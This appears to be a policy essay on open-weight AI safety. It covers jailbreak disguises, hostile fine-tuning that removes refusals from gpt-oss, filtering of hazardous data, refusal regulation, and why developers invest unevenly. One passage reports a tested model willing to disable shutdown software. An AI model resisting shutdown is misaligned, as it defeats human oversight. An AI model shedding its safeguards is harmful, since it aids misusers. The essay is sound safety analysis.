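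Results on direct requests may also make the trend look too favourable, because a developer can train a model to refuse plainly worded requests without making it much harder for determined attackers to misuse. K3.1 Pro is one example, and Qwen3-Next is a milder one. Li and colleagues ranked Qwen3-Next among the three safest models but found that one type of disguise made attacks on it 4.4 times as successful. Each release should therefore be tested with both plain and disguised requests, and the disguises need updating because developers may have trained newer models on the old ones.

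To test the effect of reinforcement learning on safety, researchers can use K2-Horizon rather than wait for Alibaba or Moonshot to publish more. Its release includes 380 saved versions of its six models, covering every stage of training, so anyone can send the same harmful requests to versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The main limitation is that reinforcement learning for the largest model began before its final supervised fine-tuning. If the model had learned few refusals by then, reinforcement learning would have had little to erode.

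## Testing what a model becomes after hostile fine-tuning

Every refusal rate so far was measured on a model as its developer released it, before anyone retrained it to cause harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing the larger gpt-oss model, retrained it as an attacker might. This is the main published example of worst-case fine-tuning.

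### The imagined attacker and the "High" threshold

OpenAI assumes an attacker who is technically skilled, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could do that wouldn't need the release.

The attacker tries to stop the model refusing and to make it more capable in biology or hacking. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but left it out because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

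OpenAI wanted to know whether this attacker could bring gpt-oss to the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues didn't measure that directly. They used tests that mostly cover harmless laboratory skills, and compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. Their argument has two steps:

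$$\text{fine-tuned gpt-oss} \;\lesssim\; \text{o3} \;<\; \text{High}$$

The comparison therefore depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. This version represents what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

The team tested the competing open-weight models R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3's thinking version. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on R1, to estimate how much web browsing would help an open model.

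### Refusals disappeared

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses to build its reasoning models. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on them fell to nearly 0%. With mild tuning, it kept its scores on general tests such as the science questions in GPQA. Whether this kind of training makes a model refuse or comply evidently depends on what the developer rewards.

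This limits what a low harmful compliance rate can tell us. As a rough model, the harm someone can do with a model depends on its willingness *w*, the share of harmful requests it complies with, and its ability *a*, how useful its help is:

$$\text{harmful help} = w \times a$$

In the FlagEval test, *w* was 30.0% for R1-0528 and 1.7% for gpt-oss-120b, so R1 as released would help a user about 18 times as often. After fine-tuning like OpenAI's, *w* would probably be close to 100% for both, leaving only the difference in *a*. Refusal rates are therefore of almost no use for judging the danger from an attacker who retrains the model.

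In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers estimate the "safety gap", which is how much more dangerous ability a model has with its safeguards removed than with them intact. On long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused them, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. A gap this wide means that much of the protection comes from refusals that an attacker can remove. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a safer model, because a model that refused nothing would have no gap at all.

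Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A misuser therefore doesn't need millions of dollars to benefit from hostile fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

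The result doesn't test the erosion explanation, because OpenAI rewarded compliance directly. OpenAI could have tested it, since it had a reasoning model that refused reliably and 264 hacking challenges with answers a program can check. Training the model on those challenges alone and then measuring its refusals of other harmful requests would have shown whether training with checkable rewards weakens refusals by itself. Wallace and colleagues don't report that measurement.

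### Results in biology

For the second aim, the team trained gpt-oss further on biology and on using a web browser. The table compares the fine-tuned model with o3 and the rival open models on OpenAI's own tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with rival open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | Lower | About level with all three |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
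| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | Lower | Clearly above all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from new technology, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3's thinking version came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so the fine-tuned model may not have beaten the best open model available when OpenAI released gpt-oss.

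The fine-tuned model's main weakness was finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it still did worse than human experts despite extra training aimed at that skill. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't help either.

Much of the improvement came from removing the model's refusals and improving its browsing, so the released gpt-oss already had much of the relevant knowledge. It scored higher than the other open models on TroubleshootingBench even before the hostile fine-tuning.

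### Results in hacking

The hacking results were weaker. OpenAI tested the model on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a flaw in a practice system to find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, which the team had kept out of training, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. In five simulated networks that required more steps, every model scored 0% without hints.

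Removing refusals made no difference because gpt-oss had never refused these challenges. Attempting exploits in the UK and US tests therefore doesn't set Kimi K3 apart from gpt-oss.

Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model had already been trained extensively as an agent, which may be why more training on hacking achieved so little. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points.

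An attacker could also just keep trying. The team estimated how far this would go with the formula

$$\text{share solved after } k \text{ attempts} = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If *p* is 10% and each attempt is independent (α = 1), 14 attempts are enough to solve 75% of the challenges. If α is 0.5, it takes 174. Wallace and colleagues estimated from gpt-oss's results that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

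### The rival models kept their original training

The comparison's main weakness is that OpenAI did hostile fine-tuning only on its own model. It used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past the other open models' refusals, but didn't give them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore underestimates how dangerous those models could become.

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. OpenAI wanted to know how much danger gpt-oss would add to existing open models. Let *a* be the ability of the fine-tuned gpt-oss, *b*ₘ the ability of rival model *m* as released, and *u*ₘ what that rival would gain from hostile fine-tuning. An attacker can always leave a model unchanged, so *u*ₘ can't be negative. Then

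$$a-\max_m\,(b_m+u_m)\;\le\;a-\max_m\,b_m$$

The left side is the added danger OpenAI wanted to know, and the right side is what it measured. Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60 on some test and the best rival scores 57 as released, so gpt-oss appears to add three points. If the rival would have gained five points from the same training, gpt-oss would actually be two points behind. On tests like these, not fine-tuning the rivals can therefore only make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's case for release.

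Only gpt-oss went through hostile fine-tuning, which is a serious problem for comparing developers. The test can't show whether gpt-oss, R1, Qwen3 or Kimi K2 would be most dangerous after such training. The closest to a like-for-like comparison was between the released gpt-oss without browsing and the other open models as released. In that comparison, at least one other model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

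OpenAI may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself. Wallace and colleagues note that they used little training data and fairly simple tools. They also didn't try training the model on large amounts of text, which an attacker might do to teach it the biology that OpenAI had filtered out.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to check its method, including METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR could recommend additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, but only ones OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether to release gpt-oss. The first results METR saw came from a trial on o4-mini.

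METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table shows what OpenAI did about those six.

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and retested every model |
| Train on biology material closer to ProtocolQA | Added such material |
| Show how results change with more computing at test time | Published plots |
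| State the attacker's assumed budget, skill and data | Added a definition |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for High, with reasons | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but didn't publish the criteria |

METR focused on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If the ProtocolQA score was wrong, OpenAI might misjudge whether a model had crossed the threshold.

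According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table adds up to eight, probably because it lists the last urgent recommendation as only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology, but it didn't share them or explain how it chose them. Without those thresholds, outsiders can't check how far the fine-tuned gpt-oss or o3 is from High, though they can check that the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, so the safety margin may have been small.

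METR wasn't fully independent in this review. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to how the published paper differed from an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

### Marginal risk as a reason to release

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on marginal risk, concluding that the model might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but wouldn't advance them much. A later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the "net new harm" from the release as limited.

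A good argument for this approach is that withholding a model protects few people if attackers can already download an equally capable one, while defenders and researchers lose its benefits. Tse and colleagues likewise regard the added risk as minimal when a model offers only abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

Marginal risk depends on what other companies have already released, so a developer that releases a dangerous model without testing it makes the next release easier to justify. The arrival of Kimi K2 and Qwen3's thinking version made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition to existing risk, although gpt-oss itself was no less dangerous. OpenAI's case for release therefore rested partly on models whose developers had published no worst-case test.

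Small increases in capability can also add up. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best one before it. Each developer could reasonably call its contribution small, but after ten releases the best open model would score 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. OpenAI's test does so through the High threshold, since a model that crossed it would be a concern even if its rivals had crossed it first.

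Tse and colleagues would set a lower limit for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. Wallace and colleagues apply the Preparedness Framework's High threshold with no extra margin for open weights. If o3 was close to High, a fine-tuned gpt-oss of similar ability might have been acceptable under OpenAI's rule but not under a stricter one.

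### Whether removing hazardous data lasts

A developer could reduce the danger from retraining by making refusals harder to remove. Researchers have proposed many such defences, but the results so far are poor. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on four open-weight models by continuing the same harmful training for longer than most studies do. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences withstand only a few hundred training steps when outside teams attack them.

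The alternative is to keep the model from learning dangerous material, so that an attacker would have to find that material and teach it to the model.

OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. To see whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but had been trained without the cut. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had left no visible deficit.

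This isn't strong evidence against filtering. Important facts appear many times, so a model trained on half of the text on a subject can still learn most of what it would have learned from all of it. The halving is also the only difference in biology data between the two models that Wallace and colleagues mention, so their comparison doesn't show what the filter for hazardous text achieved.

More thorough filtering has worked better. Casper and colleagues cite studies, including one led by Kyle O'Brien, in which removing biological risk material before pretraining greatly reduced what models knew about it, and the models resisted thousands of steps of later fine-tuning. O'Brien's filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best for whole technical subjects, but it does little to control simpler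 tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests.

O'Brien and colleagues found that even good filtering has limits: a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. An attacker can supply such sources through a browsing tool, and browsing was one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved in OpenAI's test. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle may be finding suitable training material.

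### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot took a similar approach to hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the company's account. Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, although that wasn't the goal. It traced this to security material in the reinforcement learning tasks and in the mid-training data, the selected text a model learns from between pretraining and fine-tuning. For the open release, Moonshot removed that material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

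The removal therefore seems to have affected only the later training and not K3's pretraining, which partly answers the earlier question about its scope.

Moonshot also trained a version without the filtering, so comparing the two gives a rare direct measurement of what the filtering achieved. It tested both on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code and a hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code that the model chose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's results for two other models.

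| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The rest came from training that supposedly contained no security material. General coding skill probably accounts for much of that remainder, since someone who understands a program well enough to fix it can often see how to break it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for abilities this closely tied to useful ones. Moonshot's result suggests that filtering can help a little.

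The removal makes a larger difference to the marginal risk argument. Without it, K3.1 Pro would have scored about five points above DeepSeek's open model on this test, rather than about five points below. Moonshot's stated aim is weaker, however. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* reports that the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which includes closed models. According to Maier, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been available for at least three months. But the developers of those models can monitor users and block requests, so a less capable open model could still give attackers something new.

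Moonshot hasn't published results for K3.1 Pro after hostile fine-tuning. The unfiltered version is much the same model, so it gives a rough idea of what an attacker might recover by restoring the data Moonshot removed. It scored 90.5%, but Moonshot hadn't trained it to be good at hacking, so an attacker who did might get further. An attacker with less data or computing power than Moonshot might recover less. To find out how well the removal lasts, Moonshot would have to fine-tune both versions on the same exploit tasks and measure how quickly the filtered one catches up.

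OpenAI's and Moonshot's measurements are therefore hard to compare, because only OpenAI tested an attacker's best effort and only Moonshot had an unfiltered copy of its model.

### Whether other developers have run a worst-case test

Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. They checked the documents for ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. The documents for six of the ten mentioned choosing training data for safety, but only those for gpt-oss reported a fine-tuning test. They caution that developers may do such work without reporting it. Their survey covers models released up to October 2025 and doesn't include Kimi.

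OpenAI itself doesn't run the test for every open release. According to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI relied on gpt-oss's original results for gpt-oss-safeguard, a version for classifying content, because the new training included no additional biological or hacking data. That seems reasonable, since the attacker imagined in the test could have made a similar change. Tse and colleagues recommend the stricter rule that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any major change to its training data or methods.

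The recommendation is notable because employees of Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and was formerly known as Zhipu, helped write the framework. They wrote it with Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization, and it describes worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. Z.AI first gave approved security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened the model to more users, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework's description of that release doesn't mention hostile fine-tuning.

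Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, may be another exception. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes "robust safety testing" for its open-weight models and research into separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence. This testing could include hostile fine-tuning, but the phrase alone doesn't establish that the company did any.

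## Explaining why developers invest unevenly

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with hostile fine-tuning before release, and most other developers have reported nothing similar. None of them has published what it spent on safety, so explaining why they differ requires other evidence. Laws, published commitments and statements by a company's staff are direct evidence of a reason, though perhaps not of the whole reason. A model's refusal rate is only indirect evidence of a motive, and using a motive inferred from that rate to explain the rate is circular.

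### What Chinese law requires

China sets a target for refusals and neither the EU nor the US does, so lax law is a poor explanation for the low refusal rates of R1 and Qwen3. The main binding rules in China are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which several central government ministries issued in July 2023. They cover services that offer generated content to the public in China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates AI companies and includes a guide to Chinese law, explains that such rules require companies to file their algorithms and assess security before deployment. Penalties include fines, suspension of the service and removal from app stores.

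A national standard called *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, describes how to do the assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has complied. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. Three of its tests concern what a model says:

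| Test | Smallest allowed set of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000, covering 31 risks | At least 90% of responses free of all the risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500, covering 17 risks | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups | At most 5% refused |

The first test applies to text straight from the model, so a company can't pass it with a filter alone. The third limits over-refusal.

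Political content is a large part of the refusal test. Eight of the 17 risks are violations of "socialist core values", a group that starts with subverting state power, harming the national image and separatism, and also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. The other nine are kinds of discrimination. Hacking and chemical or biological weapons aren't listed by name, though a company could include them under terrorism or content that other laws prohibit. The Future of Life Institute likewise found no binding Chinese rule that explicitly addresses the severe risks of the most capable models.

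A model could also do badly on one dangerous subject and still pass. The standard requires at least 20 questions per risk. If only 20 of a company's 500 questions were about terrorism, a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%, just above the pass mark.

How closely companies follow the standard is uncertain. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that they will all heed such guidelines as they rush to develop new models. But results from CAISI suggest that they take the political part seriously. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking questions in four languages and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. On average, they agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI has tested, scored about the same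 as K2 Thinking in Chinese.

A developer with a strong reason to restrict what a reasoning model says can evidently still do so. The evidence is imperfect because CAISI measured agreement with talking points, not refusals. Some of that agreement may come from pretraining on Chinese text shaped by censorship rather than from deliberate safety training.

In the FlagEval test, R1-0528 refused every harassment request but complied with most cybercrime requests. The law may have influenced which refusals DeepSeek trained, since the standard lists nine kinds of discrimination and doesn't mention hacking. But this is only an inference. R1-0528 complied with some requests for misinformation, which the standard does cover. And gpt-oss and Phi also refused every harassment request, so harassment requests may just be easy to refuse.

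China's existing rules apply to services, but the government may soon regulate the release of weights too. In October 2026 two ministries proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including large models. Companies would have to register before exporting them, and *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that both companies have already registered. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through an app or website without triggering the controls, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data", but the published accounts don't mention a required refusal rate. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

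### What European and American laws require

European and American laws mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Every developer must publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of open-source models are exempt from much of the technical documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

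California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, and Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits.

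The open reasoning models of 2025 were probably too small for the strictest of these rules. A common estimate of the computing used in pretraining is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. For the largest Qwen3 model, with 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens, this gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is half the EU threshold and a twentieth of California's. R1 and the first Kimi K2 come out at around 3 × 10²⁴. gpt-oss-120b has only about 5 billion active parameters, so it was probably below both thresholds too, and neither law explains why OpenAI trained it to refuse so much. Newer models such as Kimi K3 are far larger and may not escape these rules.

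The US government has also intervened in individual releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and that the government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models. Such an order can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is direct evidence of why the company did hostile fine-tuning, which tested whether gpt-oss could reach the framework's High level. The framework covers only severe risks, so it doesn't explain why gpt-oss refuses requests about harassment or fraud. For those, OpenAI could reuse methods from its commercial products, such as deliberative alignment. Having these methods must have made safety training cheaper for OpenAI than for a company starting from nothing, but OpenAI hasn't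 given this as a reason.

The framework is also less firm than it looks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute point out that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisers and that the company can adjust its requirements in response to competitors. This is some of the most direct evidence that competition can weaken safety work, and it concerns the developer whose open models refuse the most.

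Microsoft says it developed the Phi models in line with its company-wide Responsible AI principles. These help explain why Phi-4-reasoning's training data included safety examples, but they are too general to determine how many. Microsoft also has a framework for severe risks, but it is meant for the company's most capable models, and Phi-4-reasoning has only 14 billion parameters.

As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Its reviewers gave these companies a little credit for signing shared safety commitments, which one reviewer called generic. Despite the lack of a published framework, they also credited Alibaba for safety work by both its Qwen team and the company's security team.

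The institute doesn't rate Moonshot. Moonshot's clearest commitment, announced on 24 October 2026, is its aim not to release open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that eight days earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Eight days is hardly enough to train and test two versions of a very large model, so the published proposal probably didn't prompt the filtering. Moonshot may still have expected the proposal, since Chinese companies often adapt to rules before they take effect.

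### Nationality and company size

The best evidence that nationality explains the difference is Reflection's test, in which two American models, gpt-oss-120b and Reflection's own Beam, scored higher than all five Chinese models. But the ranking by Li and colleagues doesn't follow national lines. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next ranked above Google's Gemma 3, and a French model, Mistral's v0.3, was near the bottom with ByteDance's Seed-OSS. Nationality also doesn't explain why the attack success rate against Mistral's models fell by 40.2% between v0.3 and a newer model from December 2025.

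The *AI Safety Index* has a similar mixture at the bottom, where the three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, come from three continents. At the top, nationality is hard to separate from other advantages. The four highest-rated companies are all American and have closed models (Krishan, 2026, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan it was an open question whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been doing this the longest.

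Company size doesn't explain much either. ByteDance and Huawei are among China's largest technology companies, yet Li and colleagues found both companies' models less safe than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the year before. MiniMax is far smaller, but its M2 model resisted every jailbreak in Holistic AI's test.

Nationality and size also can't explain large changes within one company. Successful jailbreaks fell sharply between Alibaba's original Qwen3-235B and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next about five months later, while the company's nationality stayed the same and its size barely changed. The change must come from something specific to the models, such as better safety data.

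A developer's experience may explain more than its nationality or size, because developers can reuse data and methods from one release to the next. That would fit the improvement in later Qwen and Mistral models, though Google's Gemma didn't improve with every generation.

### Incentives and the developers' own reasons

Companies with popular chatbots risk lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. Fear of such claims may have led OpenAI to train gpt-oss more carefully, but this is only an inference. The best-known case, over the death of the teenager Adam Raine, can't have been the reason, because it began in late August 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss.

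Developers also compete for attention on capability. *China Focus* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presents Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-weight model, ranked third for overall intelligence and priced at a third of Claude Fable 5. Moonshot's launch chart for K3.1 Pro likewise had no refusal test. The chart shows what Moonshot chose to advertise, but not how much it spent on safety.

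Lack of money does little to explain why some developers skip the most basic safety work. Yong and Bach needed only 50 safety examples to prevent most of the loss of refusals in a small model. DeepSeek paid for safety training on R1 long before it reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026. Broad testing costs more, especially hostile fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did, and needs specialist staff. But a shortage of safety staff can also reflect a company's priorities. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is not short of money.

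A company that relies on filters in its own service may train fewer refusals into the weights. DeepSeek says R1 is considerably safer with its external risk controls. The Chinese standard requires services to screen what users type and to suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited content, so Chinese developers have to build much of this filtering anyway. It also requires a content-checking module for services that run on users' own devices. Someone who downloads only the weights gets none of these protections. No developer has said that its filters led it to do less safety training, so that link is an inference.

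Developers may also worry that refusals will drive users away. Hugging Face used a Chinese model after American ones refused to analyse malicious code. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defensive security, but that academics studying offensive abilities find it much harder to get. Those academics can use open models instead.

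But download figures don't suggest that refusals put most people off. CAISI found that K2 Thinking's first-month downloads from Hugging Face were less than 5% of gpt-oss's and 10% of R1's. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many as R1, even though it refuses far more. OpenAI's fame and its models' smaller size, which makes them much easier to run, probably explain a lot of this.

### Whether low-rated companies do less or publish less

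A developer decides separately whether to do safety work and whether to report it. The *AI Safety Index* shows this by grading several areas. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. One area, "Current harms", covers real incidents, privacy and military use as well as safety benchmarks.

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
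|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms but failed on risk assessment, which depends on tests a company has documented. One reviewer found Alibaba's benchmark performance stronger than expected. Much of the gap between Alibaba's overall score and Meta's higher one may come from what the two companies disclose, so the score alone doesn't show that Alibaba's models behave worse. The institute says it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer its survey, which gave companies a chance to supply missing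 evidence.

The grades are for whole companies, not individual models. OpenAI's grade mostly reflects its closed models, so it is weak evidence about gpt-oss. Meta's grade for current harms is based partly on a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, which has little to do with how often an open model refuses.

The research firm SemiAnalysis separately looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found a result for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. Companies may have tested other models without publishing the results. The count doesn't include Western companies, so it can't show how much less Chinese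 companies publish than Western ones.

The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may publish less partly because they file assessments with the government, while American companies often make voluntary public commitments. Outside testers can fill some of the gap. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes an unusual public assessment by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, which found DeepSeek V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models but still willing to disable shutdown software in some tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have also begun building a safety benchmark.

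### Whether light refusals are defensible

A developer might decide on principle that an open model should refuse little. Refusals are worth training, roughly, if

$$m\,(1-s)\,h \;>\; n\,\ell$$

Here *m* is the number of harmful requests people would make, *s* is the share of those requests that come from people who would remove or bypass the refusals, and *h* is the harm that one refusal prevents. *n* is the number of harmless requests the model would refuse, and *ℓ* is the average loss from each of these refusals.

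Supporters of light refusals can dispute every part of this. Anyone with the weights can strip the refusals out, so *s* may be close to 1 for serious attackers. If another model offers the same help, *h* is small. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a related argument to Hall. He doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting similar abilities, and he objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. In security work *n* can be large, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Moonshot says open models help more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

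The argument is much weaker for other subjects. Someone in a crisis who asks a chatbot about suicide methods is unlikely to retrain it first, so *s* is near zero and a good response can prevent a great deal of harm. A determined attacker who wants help with a chemical weapon might well remove the refusals. But refusing plain requests for such help affects very few legitimate users, and it still stops misusers who lack the skill or patience to get around the refusals. Even if 90% of misusers bypassed them, a tenth of the benefit would remain.

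Developers can also reduce *n* without giving up refusals. Qwen did this with Qwen3-4B by penalizing needless refusals during safety training. A developer could therefore let its model analyse malicious code and still have it refuse requests for help attacking a hospital.

Anyone who defends light refusal training because attackers can undo it also has a reason to invest in protections that are harder to remove. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking data, though this only modestly reduced its model's hacking ability. A developer could also run a worst-case test and withhold a model that proved too dangerous. But one that trains few refusals, filters no hazardous data and tests nothing can't justify those choices by pointing out that refusals are easy to remove.
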